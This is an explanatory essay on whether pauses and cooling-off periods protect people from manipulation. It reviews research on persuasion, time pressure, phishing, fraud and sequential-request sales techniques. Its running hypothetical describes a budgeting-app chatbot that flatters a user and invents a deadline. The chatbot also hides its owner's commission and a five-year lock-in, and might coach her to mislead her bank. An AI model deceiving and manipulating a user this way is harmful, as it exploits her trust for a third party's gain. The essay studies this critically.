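# Time pressure, deliberation and whether pauses protect people against manipulation

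## What manipulation is and why a pause might protect against it

Manipulation is influence that works by evading a person's judgement or exploiting a weakness in it, often while the influencer hides their aim. Salesmen, politicians and fraudsters can all manipulate people, and researchers now worry that the chatbots people ask about their money, health and relationships can too. The usual remedy is a pause. Legislators give some buyers time to cancel, banks hold certain transfers, and people are often told to sleep on a decision. The idea is that hurry, or the flow of a conversation, keeps people from looking closely at what they hear, and that with more time they would examine it and choose better.

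This is plausible, but it combines several claims, and a pause can fail to protect people if any of them is false. A clear account of what manipulation is and how people examine a message helps identify which claims might be false.

### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and honest error

Persuasion, broadly defined, is any influence on beliefs or choices through a message. It includes rational persuasion, in which the speaker offers reasons that the listener can weigh. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) associates rational persuasion with transparent goals and room for reflection. It contrasts manipulation with coercion, which restricts a person's options by force. In a robbery at knifepoint, for example, the victim is coerced. She can still reason well, and she hands over the wallet because that is the sensible choice, so time to think would not change her decision.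 Manipulation leaves a person's options open but interferes with how they choose among them.

Honest error also differs from manipulation. An adviser who recommends a poor pension fund because she misread the fee table has misled her client without manipulating him, though he may lose just as much money. She has no aim that depends on misleading him and will correct herself when somebody shows her the table, whereas a manipulator has a reason to keep him misled.

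Philosophers agree more on these contrasts than on what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) surveys the rival accounts and raises difficulties for all of them. One influential view is that manipulation works by concealment. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weak points in how she decides. But a mother who sighs that nobody visits her any more hides very little, as does a teenager who nags for a phone, and people commonly call both manipulative. Klenk's *(Online) manipulation* (2021) takes such cases to refute the concealment view. It proposes that manipulation is careless influence, in which the manipulator wants a result and doesn't much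 care whether his method gives the other person a good reason for it.

Other writers describe manipulation as influence that bypasses reasoning. Read literally, this definition covers very little besides subliminal advertising (as people imagine it working), since people who are flattered or frightened are still thinking. If it is broadened to any non-rational influence, it also covers graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for an interview. In 1978, Joel Rudinow proposed that a manipulator either deceives the target or plays on a supposed weakness, which includes the pressure tactics that a definition based only on deception leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such an either-or definition does not explain what its two parts have in common. For thinking about pauses, it is probably still most useful to define manipulation mainly as exploiting a weakness,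 often with a hidden aim, because this covers guilt trips as well as cons.

Each account of manipulation suggests a different way a pause might help. If manipulation works because the target never starts reasoning, time may be enough. If it works by hiding an aim, the target needs to learn that aim, and an hour alone with the message may not reveal it. If it works by exploiting a weakness, a pause is more likely to help with excitement or anger, which tend to pass, than with loneliness or not knowing how a financial bond works, which will remain the next day.

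Manipulation by software can be hard to tell apart from honest error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes separating harmful manipulation from legitimate influence as an open problem, and the question of intent makes it harder. Suppose an algorithm tries many notifications and keeps those that sell the most. It could settle on tactics that anyone would call manipulative in a human salesman, although no programmer chose them. Philosophers' proposals range from dropping the requirement of intent to blaming the designer for taking too little care. For the person targeted, the label matters less than how the tactics are selected, because an algorithm that keeps whatever works may end up with tactics that also work on people who have paused.

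### Two models of how people examine a message

Scrutiny means examining a message's arguments, its source and what it leaves out. Much of the research on it starts from two models that psychologists developed around 1980. Even Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), who argued that persuasion follows a single route, credited both models with inspiring most of the work in their field.

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed the elaboration likelihood model. They use "elaboration" to mean thinking about the merits of a message's claims, which people do to varying degrees. As *The Elaboration Likelihood Model* (Petty, 2020) explains, a person who is both motivated and able to think about a message weighs its arguments (the central route), and the outcome depends on whether her thoughts are mostly favourable or mostly unfavourable. If she lacks the motivation or the ability, she may still change her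 view because of something simpler, such as an attractive speaker (the peripheral route). For example, students who read about a proposal to raise tuition at their own university responded to the quality of the arguments, while students who read about a distant university responded to the number of arguments.

Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, made a similar distinction in what became the heuristic-systematic model. People who process a message systematically try to understand and test its arguments, while those who process it heuristically apply a rule of thumb, such as that experts are usually right, that people tend to agree with those they like, or that a view the rest of the audience rejects is probably wrong. Chaiken argued that rules of thumb are quicker and easier but less reliable, so people make the effort to check arguments when being right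 matters to them. In her first experiment, students who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the speaker's likability made no difference to them. Students who didn't expect a discussion were influenced by the speaker's likability but not by the number of arguments.

Shang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical basis and occurrence of internet fraud victimisation*, describe a stopping rule from the same model. People want a certain degree of confidence in a judgement before they feel comfortable with it. They are likely to stop if a rule of thumb gives them that confidence, and to start examining the content if it does not.

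In both models, time is only one of the things people need to evaluate an argument. Hurry, like distraction, mainly reduces their ability to do so, and a pause can restore that ability. But a pause has no obvious effect on motivation. Someone already satisfied with what a confident expert has said will see no reason to use the extra time to check the expert's arguments.

Petty's model also gives some reason to doubt that more thought always helps the target. Emotion still affects people when they think hard; a happy mood, for example, can make good consequences seem more likely. An expert source can make people more confident in their own thoughts about what the expert told them. Attitudes that people form through hard thinking also last longer, resist counter-arguments better and predict behaviour better than attitudes they form with little thought. This is good if they reasoned well, but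 if a skilled manipulator supplied all the material they thought about, a pause could leave them more firmly convinced than agreeing quickly would have.

### The argument for pausing

Spelled out, the case for a pause has four premises.

1. Hurry and conversational momentum reduce scrutiny. (Conversational momentum is a handy label, not a technical term, for the pull of earlier steps and of the next expected reply towards agreement.)
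2. More thought produces better decisions.
3. A pause produces that thought.
4. Thought during the pause exposes the manipulation and changes the choice.

From these it follows that a pause protects people against manipulation. Take away any one of them and it no longer follows.

Some manipulation does not depend on hurrying the target. A swindler who writes to a widower every evening for six months has given him plenty of time to think, so a pause would not restore any lost scrutiny, and premise 1 does not apply. Premise 2 could fail because the extra thought leads to a bad decision, as when a shopper talks herself into a purchase by thinking up uses for it.

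Premise 3 fails when the person does not spend the pause thinking. It can also fall short when she does think but has too little information. In *Evidence that unconscious thinking influences persuasion based on argument quality*, Handley and Runnion (2011) played students a speeded-up message and told some of them to think it over for three minutes. Those students did not clearly favour strong arguments over weak ones, though the overall difference between the conditions was not statistically significant.

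Premise 4 is the most demanding because it contains two claims. The first is that thinking will expose the manipulation. Shang and colleagues describe a model in which people detect deception in four stages. They notice something odd, form a suspicion, test it against some standard, and then make an overall judgment. In one study they cite, eighty MBA students had to judge whether a trading site was genuine, and skill at the testing stage strongly separated those who succeeded from those who failed. Time alone might well help somebody notice something odd, but testing a suspicion usually takes an outside standard, such as a public register or a second quote, which thinking doesn't provide.

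The other claim, that people choose differently once they notice the manipulation, is not always true. A son who sees through his mother's guilt trip may visit her anyway. Chatbots pose a further problem. As Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) point out in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, a user who learns that an AI is manipulating her does not necessarily know how to respond.

A chain of premises like this can often fail even when each premise is likely to hold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the four premises holds in eight out of ten cases where the earlier ones hold. All four then hold in only about four cases out of ten (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41).

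A pause might also protect someone who doesn't use it to think. The impulse can fade, or the seller can lose interest and leave. The protection then comes from the delay rather than from deliberation, so anyone who recommends pauses for these reasons needs different evidence.

### Kinds of pause

Pauses differ in what happens during them. In a bare delay, such as a frozen screen or a silent hold on a payment, the person learns nothing new and has nothing to do. A structured pause brings a task, a question, a warning or new information. One kind, called cognitive forcing, makes people write down their own answer before they see a computer's. Smith and colleagues built another, a chat interface that interrupts the conversation with a mandatory notice about manipulation. If a structured pause works, the reason may be the notice or the task rather than the wait, so its success is poor evidence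 that bare delays work.

The timing of the pause also matters. It can come before the advice, during the conversation, or between the advice and the action. A cooling-off period, a time fixed by law in which a buyer may withdraw from a purchase or must wait before completing it, falls between the advice and the action or just after the action.

### An offer that closes in twenty minutes

Suppose Marta, who keeps £20,000 in an ordinary savings account, asks the chatbot in a budgeting app whether her money could earn more. The chatbot compliments her on her discipline and mentions that an award-winning fund manager and eleven thousand other users have chosen a bond that pays 8% a year. It adds that the offer closes in twenty minutes, but the deadline is invented and the same offer will be available tomorrow. It does not mention that the app's owner earns a commission on each sale, that deposit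 insurance does not cover the bond, or that she could not withdraw her money for five years.

That message contains cues of liking, expertise and popularity, which people who rely on rules of thumb may use to judge it. The deadline is an urgency cue, a claim that time is short, which can hurry Marta whether or not it is true.

A ten-second delay before the chatbot answers would do little for her, since she has no message to examine yet. It might help her a lot if the app used that moment to ask when she expects to need the money. If she wrote "new roof, next spring", she would have a standard of her own before the chatbot tried to persuade her, and a reason to ask how soon she could withdraw, though she would still know nothing about the commission.

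If the chat froze for three minutes mid-conversation, Marta could reread the message and wonder why a bond needs a countdown. But the countdown would keep running, so she would come back with less time to decide. A pause that doesn't extend the deadline can therefore make the time pressure worse. She would also come back to the same chatbot, which could answer her doubts with more reassurance. A notice that the app earns a commission on the bond would reveal the hidden aim, but someone has to supply that notice, and the app's owner has a strong incentive not to.

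The last opportunity for a pause is after Marta has agreed but before the money leaves. If her bank holds the transfer overnight, the twenty-minute deadline will pass. She may then find the offer still open and realise that the deadline was false, which is about as much as a delay alone can do to expose manipulation. Or the chatbot may tell her that it has reserved her place, and she may spend the evening deciding what to do with £1,600 a year in interest. A bank employee could call to ask who recommended the bond and explain that deposit insurance does not cover it, giving her facts she could not have worked out by herself. Even that call might fail if the chatbot had coached her on what to tell the bank.

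The five-year lock-in makes this late pause especially valuable. If Marta could withdraw next week at no cost, she could do her thinking afterwards. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) lists reversibility among the factors that affect how serious manipulation is, meaning whether the person can undo the action they were steered into.

The effect of these pauses depends on the facts of the case. If the app earned no commission and the chatbot had misread the bond's terms, she would probably find the mistake after a few minutes with the issuer's documents, and nobody would have a motive to keep her from reading them. If the bond were sound and the deadline real, the overnight hold would make her miss the offer.

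## How time pressure changes the scrutiny of a message

Premise 1 is that hurry reduces scrutiny. Scrutiny is hard to observe directly. Marta could stare at the chatbot's offer for ten minutes without examining it, and her account of how carefully she read it might be wrong. Psychologists therefore infer scrutiny from what changes people's minds.

### Strong and weak arguments

In the standard test, researchers write arguments for a proposal and try them out on a small group. They label an argument strong if it mostly prompts favourable thoughts and weak if it mostly prompts objections. They then give new participants either the strong or the weak set, some under a condition that might reduce scrutiny, such as noise or a deadline, and ask everyone what they think of the proposal. People who examined the arguments should like the proposal much more if they got the strong set, while the choice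 of set should make little difference to people who barely examined them.

Suppose, with invented ratings out of ten, that unhurried readers give the proposal 7 after strong arguments and 3 after weak ones, while hurried readers give it 6 and 4. The gap has halved, which suggests that hurried readers scrutinize the arguments less. Hurry has made the weak arguments more persuasive and the strong ones less so, but the average rating is 5 in both groups, so it has not made people easier to persuade overall.

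Petty, Wells and Brock reported this pattern for distraction in 1976. Earlier experiments had suggested that distracted people are easier to persuade, perhaps because they are too busy to argue back. In the 1976 study, students listened to a message about tuition fees while noting where an X flashed up on a screen, at a rate the researchers varied. More distraction made students agree more with weak arguments, because they had less chance to think of objections, but less with strong ones, because the thoughts it interrupted were mostly favourable. Petty and Cacioppo went on to build the elaboration likelihood model. Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects mostly supported the model's central prediction, according to *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, an explainer on the educational website Simply Psychology.

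If time pressure acts like distraction, it won't always help a manipulator. A fraudster can invent strong arguments, which time pressure would then make less persuasive.

In *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, Areni and Lutz (1988) concluded from an experiment that the test also confuses an argument's strength with its valence. Roughly, strength is how well the argument supports its claim, and valence is how welcome the claim would be if it were true. A return of 8% a year is very welcome, so it would probably count as a strong argument in a tryout even without evidence. If Marta responds to it, she has noticed the size of the return but may not have considered whether anyone will pay it.

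### From distraction to hurry

There is good reason to expect hurry to act like distraction, because objecting to a claim takes attention and a little time. A reader has to remember something relevant and compare it with the claim. Distraction uses up her attention, and a deadline can arrive before she has finished. According to both main models of persuasion, as Kruglanski and Thompson summarise them, hurried readers should respond less to the arguments and more to cues such as the speaker's expertise.

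Time pressure differs from distraction. A distracted listener hears the whole message but gives it only part of her attention. A hurried reader can give the message her full attention but may have time to read only part of it, and she has some choice over which part.

Ratneshwar and Chaiken (1991), in *Comprehension's Role in Persuasion*, tested the prediction more directly. They showed people a description of a novel product and said its inventor was either an expert or a novice. In one study they varied how long people could look at the description. The inventor's expertise affected opinions of the product among people who had understood little of the description, but not among those who had understood more.

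This supports premise 1, but it suggests that the short viewing time mattered because it kept people from understanding the description. In another study, Ratneshwar and Chaiken varied people's background knowledge instead of the viewing time and got the same result. Someone who doesn't know how a bond works may therefore rely on the fund manager's reputation however much time she has. But confusion doesn't always help the expert. In a pilot study, people who couldn't follow a description blamed the source and thought less of it.

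Moderate pressure may also differ in kind from severe pressure. In *Message sidedness in advertising*, Kao put 336 students under low, moderate or high time pressure and showed them either a one-sided advertisement or a two-sided one, which also gives some arguments against the product. Students who enjoy thinking hard found the two-sided version more persuasive under low or moderate pressure, but the difference disappeared under high pressure. Premise 1 predicts this, since these students are the most likely to notice what an advertisement contains when they have time.

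The other students preferred the one-sided advertisement under low and high pressure and the two-sided one under moderate pressure, which is harder to explain. Across all the students, moderate pressure also produced more favourable attitudes to the advertisement than either extreme. Perhaps a little pressure makes people concentrate, so that scrutiny rises before it falls, but such an irregular pattern could also be partly due to chance.

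### Measuring how well people tell true from false

An opinion of a new product is neither right nor wrong, so these experiments can't show whether hurry makes people believe falsehoods. Testing that requires some messages known to be true and others known to be false. *Email fraud* (Jones, Towse and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier study by Yan and Gozu in which people who read emails carefully identified more of them as fraudulent than people who answered at first sight. But all the emails were fraudulent, so anyone who called every email a fraud would have scored perfectly. Careful reading may have made people better at telling fraudulent emails from genuine ones, or just more suspicious.

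Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics, separates these possibilities. Let H be the share of true items that a person judges true, and F the share of false items that she judges true. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. The first measure, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is her ability to tell true from false, which is 0 if she is only guessing. The second, c, is her bias, which is negative if she leans towards answering "true" and positive if she leans towards "false".

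Suppose a reader with plenty of time accepts 80% of true statements and 30% of false ones as true. Since z(80%) is 0.842 and z(30%) is −0.524, her d′ is 1.37. In a hurry, she accepts 72% of the true statements and 36% of the false ones. These rates, like the others in the table, are invented.

| Reader | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With plenty of time | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| In a hurry | 72% | 36% | 0.94 | −0.11 |
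| With plenty of time, but more trusting | 91% | 49% | 1.37 | −0.66 |

Time pressure has cut her d′ by almost a third but barely changed c. If she had simply become more trusting, she would have accepted more statements of both kinds, so c would have fallen a lot and d′ would have stayed the same.

If half the statements are true, a hurried reader accepts 54% of all statements, compared with 55% when she has time, so in this sense she is no more gullible overall. But she believes more of the false statements, which is enough for a fraudster to benefit, and she also turns down honest offers more often.

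### Headlines and emails under a deadline

*Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2022) found much the same pattern with real news. The researchers showed 760 Americans 32 headlines each, half of them true, in the format of a Facebook post, and paid five pence for each one they correctly judged true or false. About half had no time limit. The others saw a six-second countdown for each headline and earned nothing for late answers. The limit was not very harsh, since people in a pilot study had taken a median of 6.9 seconds.

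The hurried participants judged 69.6% of the headlines correctly, compared with 72.7% for the others, or about one extra mistake per 32 headlines. In the researchers' statistical model, discrimination between true and false headlines fell from 1.44 to 1.17 on a scale similar to d′. Both groups leaned towards calling headlines false, and hurrying made no clear difference to this tendency (estimated shift 0.05, 95% credible interval −0.02 to 0.13).

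It is less clear that the deadline worked by preventing reflection. People who did well on a short set of trick questions, where it helps to check one's first answer, were also better at judging headlines. If hurry prevented reflection, their advantage should have shrunk under the countdown, but Sultan and colleagues found no clear sign that it did. Six seconds may be enough time for a quick thinker to reflect. A headline also contains very little argument to examine, so people may judge it mostly by its source and what they already know.

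An earlier experiment by Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), which Sultan and colleagues describe, also found worse judgments of headlines under a deadline. But the hurried participants had to do a second mental task at the same time, so distraction may have caused part of the effect.

Jones and colleagues tested something closer to manipulation, phishing emails, which pretend to come from a trusted sender in order to get a password or a payment. They asked 224 university students and staff, with an average age of 19, to rate 36 emails from "definitely phishing" to "definitely legitimate". Half were phishing and the rest were genuine, and most had arrived in the researchers' own inboxes. One group had five minutes for the whole task, about eight seconds per email. The other worked at its own pace and took 10 to 15 minutes.

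Average d′ was 1.00 in the hurried group and 1.19 in the unhurried one. The gap is about a third of a standard deviation, and time pressure accounted for about 3% of the variation in people's scores. Given a random phishing email and a random genuine one, hurried people would rate the phishing email as more suspicious about 73% of the time, and unhurried people about 76%. Jones and colleagues call the effect relatively small. They say it gives some support to "Take Five", a British campaign that urges people to stop and think before sharing personal or financial details, but that time pressure may be only a small factor. They did not report bias separately for the two groups, so their experiment can't show whether hurry also made people more trusting.

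Spotting fakes was easier in both experiments than it is in everyday life, because participants knew that some of the items were fake and that their job was to find them. In the four-stage model that Shang and colleagues describe, the participants were already suspicious when they started. Time pressure may do more harm to someone who has no reason yet to be on guard. Jones and colleagues accept that their task may exaggerate how accurate people are, but their experiment doesn't show how much larger the effect of time pressure would be outside the laboratory.

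### Repetition, familiarity and other cues

If hurried people examine the content of a message less, they should rely more on other cues. One of the best documented is repetition: people tend to believe a statement more if they have come across it before. Psychologists call this the truth effect. A common explanation is that a repeated statement is easier to take in, and people mistake this ease for truth. If so, the effect should be stronger when people have no time to think of anything else.

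Three experiments at the University of Mannheim found no such growth. In each one, people first sorted trivia statements, for example by topic, without judging whether they were true. After a five-minute break, they judged the truth of a mix of old and new statements, either under a deadline or with no time limit.

In the first experiment, 70 people read obscure claims, such as how long a wombat takes to digest a meal, and the hurried group had 0.65 seconds to answer. People judged 61% of the repeated statements true and 51% of the new ones, and the deadline did not change this gap, known as the truth effect. But each statement stayed on the screen for three seconds before the answer buttons appeared, so fast readers might have made up their minds before the time limit began. So in the second experiment, 149 people heard recordings of the statements, and the hurried group had one second to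 answer after each one ended. The third experiment, with 98 people, based each hurried person's deadline on their normal speed and reworded the repeated statements so that nobody could recognise them from the opening words. The truth effect appeared in both of these experiments and was no larger under time pressure.

An experiment can fail to find a difference because it is too small, but the researchers also calculated that the combined data were about 16 times more likely if hurry does not strengthen the truth effect than if it does. The effect was slightly smaller in the hurried groups, although that difference could easily be chance.

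Sultan and colleagues similarly found that participants were much more likely to call a headline true if they thought they had seen it before, and that this tendency was slightly weaker under a deadline. Participants also favoured headlines that suited their politics, about equally with and without a deadline. Hurry did not cause these biases, so extra time may not protect someone who has heard a false claim several times or wants it to be true.

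The Mannheim experiments also complicate the finding that hurry makes people worse at telling true from false, because hurried people did as well as unhurried people in the two experiments that included easy statements. This is probably because people either know a piece of trivia or don't, and those who do recall it almost at once. A phishing email is different because the reader has to look for clues, such as an odd sender address. Hurry probably does its harm when a judgment takes several steps.

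The second Mannheim experiment is an exception to the finding that hurry does not affect bias. In that experiment, hurried people called 56% of all statements true and unhurried people 52%, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference did not appear in the other two experiments, so hurry may sometimes make people slightly more accepting, but not reliably.

Treating hurry and distraction as interchangeable is also risky. Garcia-Marques and colleagues (2016) found a slightly larger truth effect when people had to keep eight letters in mind, were told to answer by intuition, or both. On a seven-point scale, repetition raised belief by 1.4 points under both conditions and by 1.1 points under neither. These experiments differed from those with deadlines in many other ways, but holding letters in mind may interfere with memory in a way that a deadline does not. If so, Petty,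 Wells and Brock's result is weaker evidence about hurry than it first seems.

Results on cues are therefore mixed. Ratneshwar and Chaiken found that people relied more on an expert when a short viewing time kept them from understanding the description, while the effect of repetition did not grow. A rival account may help explain this. As Simply Psychology summarises it, the supposed two routes to persuasion are a single process that handles both easy and hard information. On that view, hurry should favour whatever a person can take in quickly, whether a cue or an argument. Marta could absorb "8% a year" as fast as "award-winning", but she would miss the five-year lock-in, which the chatbot never mentioned and which she would have to think to ask about.

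### Real deadlines and urgency cues

In most of these experiments, the researchers actually limited people's time, whereas a manipulator can usually only claim that time is short. Marta's countdown might hurry her, and then premise 1 would apply. But it might also make her afraid of missing out, or lead her to think the bond is scarce and therefore valuable, and these reactions could push her towards buying even if she read every word. It might instead make her suspicious, since people have learned to associate countdowns with hard selling.

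In *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility*, Lyu, Gao and Zhang (2025) recruited 170 people through groups on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, and asked them to judge 16 real-life situations, half fraudulent and half genuine. Some situations offered a gain, such as unexpected money. Others threatened a loss, as real fraudsters do when they pose as police officers and tell people to move their savings to a "safe account". One group had no time limit. For the other, each page advanced automatically after a set time, and the instructions warned that missing answers could affect payment.

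The hurried group was worse at telling fraudulent situations from genuine ones. Its average d′ was 1.70, against 2.49 for the other group (these figures appear to be sums of the scores for the two kinds of fraud). As with the emails, time pressure accounted for only a small part of the variation, about 4.5%. The deadline significantly worsened performance only for frauds that threatened a loss, not for those that offered a gain.

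Lyu and colleagues attribute this to how obvious the warning signs are. An offer of free money looks suspicious at a glance, so people reject it quickly whether or not they are in a hurry. A threat to close somebody's bank account is less obviously fake, so people need longer to recognize it. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The experiment also had only four fraudulent and four genuine situations of each kind, so one different answer moved a person's hit rate by 25 percentage points. According to the paper, participants were told that a rating of 4 meant credible, but its scoring rules count a 4 as a judgment of fraud. The positive d′ scores suggest that the actual scoring was the right way round, since otherwise most people would have done worse than guessing.

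The deadline in this experiment was fairly generous. Lyu and colleagues took the unhurried group's average time for each page and rounded it up, for instance from 36 seconds to 40, so a typical reader could have finished. Yet the hurried group reported feeling much more pressed for time, and it did worse. Slow readers may have run out of time, or people may have worried about the clock and their pay and rushed unnecessarily. If worry was the cause, announcing a limit did some of the harm, as an urgency cue might.

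Experiments on urgency cues themselves are harder to interpret. As evidence about time pressure, Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which students were more likely to respond to fraudulent messages that contained a time limit. But a message that claims a time limit can make people respond out of fear as well as hurry, and an experiment that adds "act today or lose your account" to a message cannot separate the two. Real fraud usually combines them. Lyu and colleagues also cite research by Harrison and colleagues, which found that phishing emails tend to combine words such as "deadline" with a threat that the reader is about to lose an account, and a content analysis that found fear-inducing tactics in more than 60% of phishing emails.

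The experiments on headlines, emails and trivia avoid this confusion, because both groups saw the same items and only the time differed. But some of the effect may again have come from stress rather than from having less time. Sultan and colleagues' participants watched a countdown and could lose money, and Jones and colleagues reminded their hurried group to work as quickly as possible.

A better experiment than any described here would vary the real time limit and the claimed one separately. Some people would see a countdown with no real limit behind it, some would have a real limit but no countdown in the message, and the rest would have both or neither. Half of the messages would have to be genuine, since honest sellers also set deadlines. If the countdown worked by hurrying people, d′ should fall. If it made the offer seem valuable, people should accept more messages, genuine or not,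 and if it aroused suspicion, they should accept fewer.

### How well premise 1 holds for time pressure

Premise 1 holds in a modest form for real deadlines. Hurried people were worse at judging headlines in the United States, emails at a British university and fraud scenarios in China, so the result is unlikely to depend on one unusual set of items. It seems to hold mainly for messages that a person has to think through. There is weaker evidence that hurry makes people rely more on cues, and little evidence that it makes them more gullible in general.

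The idea that urgency cues work by reducing scrutiny is mostly an extrapolation. A false deadline may well reduce scrutiny when somebody believes it, but nobody has shown here that this is the main reason such deadlines work. If someone buys a bond because a countdown makes it seem valuable, giving them more time to read the terms won't address that.

Judging a message also differs from acting on it. These participants had no savings at stake, and none was talking to someone who could answer their doubts, a conversation that may itself create pressure. A real target has more reason to be careful, but she also faces a manipulator who can choose the moment and keep up the pressure for much longer than six seconds. The effect of hurry could be considerably larger or smaller for her than for these participants.

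Still, the laboratory results suggest a limit on what extra time can do. In Sultan and colleagues' experiment, people gave about 3 fewer correct answers in every 100 under a countdown. People without a countdown still got 27 in 100 wrong, and even a pause that fully removed the time pressure would not prevent those mistakes.

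## How conversations carry people towards agreement

Premise 1 covers conversational momentum as well as hurry, and momentum can build without a deadline. People who have agreed to one thing may find it awkward to refuse the next, and people who are asked a direct question usually feel they should answer it.

Marta's chatbot could exploit this in several ways. It could get her to do something trivial, such as naming a savings goal, before it brings up the bond. It could suggest investing all £20,000, wait for her to refuse, and then propose £2,000. It could also end every message with a question. The first two are old sales techniques, and psychologists have tested both in experiments that leave days between requests. If pauses protect people against these techniques, they should work less well when the requests are days apart.

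These experiments measure compliance, meaning whether people do or agree to do what the persuader asks, but not how carefully they consider the request. Someone who has signed one petition may read the next just as carefully and still feel more inclined to sign it, so a rise in compliance doesn't prove that momentum works by reducing scrutiny.

### A small yes before a bigger request

In the foot-in-the-door technique, the persuader gets agreement to a small request and then makes a larger one. Freedman and Fraser published the best-known demonstration in 1966. According to a W. W. Norton textbook, only 17% of one group of residents agreed to have a large, unattractive billboard in their yard for a week. The researchers first asked another group to put a three-inch "Be a Safe Driver" sign in a window, and nearly all agreed. Two weeks later, 76% of this group accepted the billboard.

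The effect was still very large after two weeks, which is far longer than most pauses anyone would propose for a conversation. The usual explanation is that people who agree to a small request come to see themselves as the sort of person who supports road safety, and act accordingly. There is no obvious reason for that self-image to fade overnight.

Later experiments mostly found a weaker effect. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, combined them in a meta-analysis and found a correlation of .17 between the technique and compliance, even under the best conditions. If about half of people comply overall, the technique raises compliance by roughly 17 percentage points, compared with 59 in the billboard experiment. It worked only for prosocial requests, such as requests for a charity, so these results may not apply to someone selling a bond. The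 time between the two requests made no difference to how well the technique worked.

Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, suspected that the effect of a gap between two requests depends on who makes the second. They recruited 181 students who thought they had come to fill in personality tests. While most of the students sat working in a hallway, a woman posing as a charity volunteer asked each of them to wear a small button on their backpack. Either the same woman or another, who seemed to represent a different charity, then asked them to work a three-hour shift handing out leaflets about heart disease. This larger request came either almost at once or two days later. In a control group that heard only the larger request, 27.0% agreed.

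| Who made the larger request | Agreed when asked at once | Agreed when asked two days later |
|---|---|---|
| The same volunteer | 7.0% | 62.5% |
| A different volunteer | 51.4% | 50.0% |

Only one combination failed to raise agreement, which was the same person asking again straight away. Just 3 students out of 43 said yes to her, so she would have done better never to mention the button. Waiting two days took her from the worst result in the experiment to the best. For a different volunteer, the gap made almost no difference. (The difference between 62.5% and 50% amounts to only four students, so it could easily be chance.)

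Chartrand and colleagues offer two explanations for the refusals. People who feel pushed may say no to assert their freedom, which psychologists call reactance. They may also think that someone who has just received a favour shouldn't ask for another before giving anything back. Either feeling could fade during the two-day delay, while whatever inclined the students to agree to the second request evidently lasted. However, the experiment did not measure either feeling.

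Chartrand and colleagues acknowledge that earlier experiments had mixed results when the same person asked twice without a gap. Some found less agreement, some found more and some found no change. Guadagno, Asher and colleagues (2001), in *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No*, also mention work in which too short a gap produced resistance. The evidence is too mixed to conclude that delays generally help persuaders who use this technique, but there is little sign that delays reliably hinder them.

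These gaps also differ from the pauses people usually recommend. The students didn't know a second request was coming, so they had two days to forget their irritation but no reason to think about the leaflets. An overnight hold on Marta's transfer would come after the chatbot's main request, when she would know what she was being asked to do. The experiments test whether the influence of an earlier step fades by itself, but they can't show whether someone who sleeps on the larger request is more likely to turn it down.

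### A big no before a smaller request

The door-in-the-face technique reverses the order. The persuader makes an extreme request, expecting a refusal, and then makes a more moderate one. UT Austin News' *Popular ‘Door-in-the-Face’ Persuasion Strategy Can Sometimes Backfire, Study Shows* (2013) gives the example of a fundraiser who asks for $500 and then for a smaller sum.

The usual explanation is reciprocity. The persuader seems to have made a concession, so the listener feels obliged to make one too. That obligation should be short-lived, because the second request looks like a concession only while the first is fresh in the listener's mind, not a week later.

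Cann, Sherman and Elkes (1975) compared the two techniques in one field experiment. They got some people to agree to a small request and others to refuse a large one. Everyone then heard a moderate request, either immediately or seven to ten days later. People who had agreed to the small request tended to agree again, with or without the delay. Refusing the large request made people more likely to accept the moderate one if it came immediately, as the idea of a concession predicts, but after the delay they tended to refuse again.

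The meta-analysis by Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon had a similar result. Door-in-the-face had an average correlation with compliance of .15 and worked only when the gap between the two requests was brief. So a break might well help Marta if she took it after refusing to invest £20,000 and before hearing about the £2,000. A break after the smaller request might also let the feeling of obligation fade, but these experiments did not test that.

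Even this result is in some doubt. Feeley and colleagues pooled a larger set of experiments in 2012 and found that the technique clearly worked without a delay, but they found no statistically significant difference between requests with and without one. The difference could still be real, especially if few experiments used long gaps, so this weakens the earlier finding without overturning it.

Feeley and colleagues also examined verbal agreement and behaviour separately. Robert Cialdini, who introduced the technique to psychology in 1975, had claimed a sizeable effect on behaviour, but Feeley told the University at Buffalo that the accumulated studies did not support this. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) gives a correlation of .14 for verbal agreement and .08 for behaviour. The effect on behaviour may be smaller partly because people usually act later, when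 their sense of obligation has had time to fade. But some people say yes just to get rid of a fundraiser and never intend to turn up, so the delay doesn't change their decision.

### The pressure to answer at once

People dislike breaking the rhythm of a conversation. In *In negotiation, use silence to improve outcomes for all*, Walsh quotes the MIT researcher Jared Curhan, who says that negotiators often feel they must answer a tricky question immediately to avoid looking weak or disrupting the flow.

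Curhan, Overbeck and colleagues (2022) studied pauses in negotiation in *Silence is golden*. Pairs of participants played a job candidate and a recruiter who had to agree on several parts of a pay package. In the first study, a computer program picked out silences of at least three seconds. Breakthroughs that made the deal better for both sides were more likely after these silences than at any other point. This is only a correlation, and perhaps people go quiet when they already have a promising idea. But in later studies, the researchers privately told at least one negotiator to use silence, and this also led to better deals.

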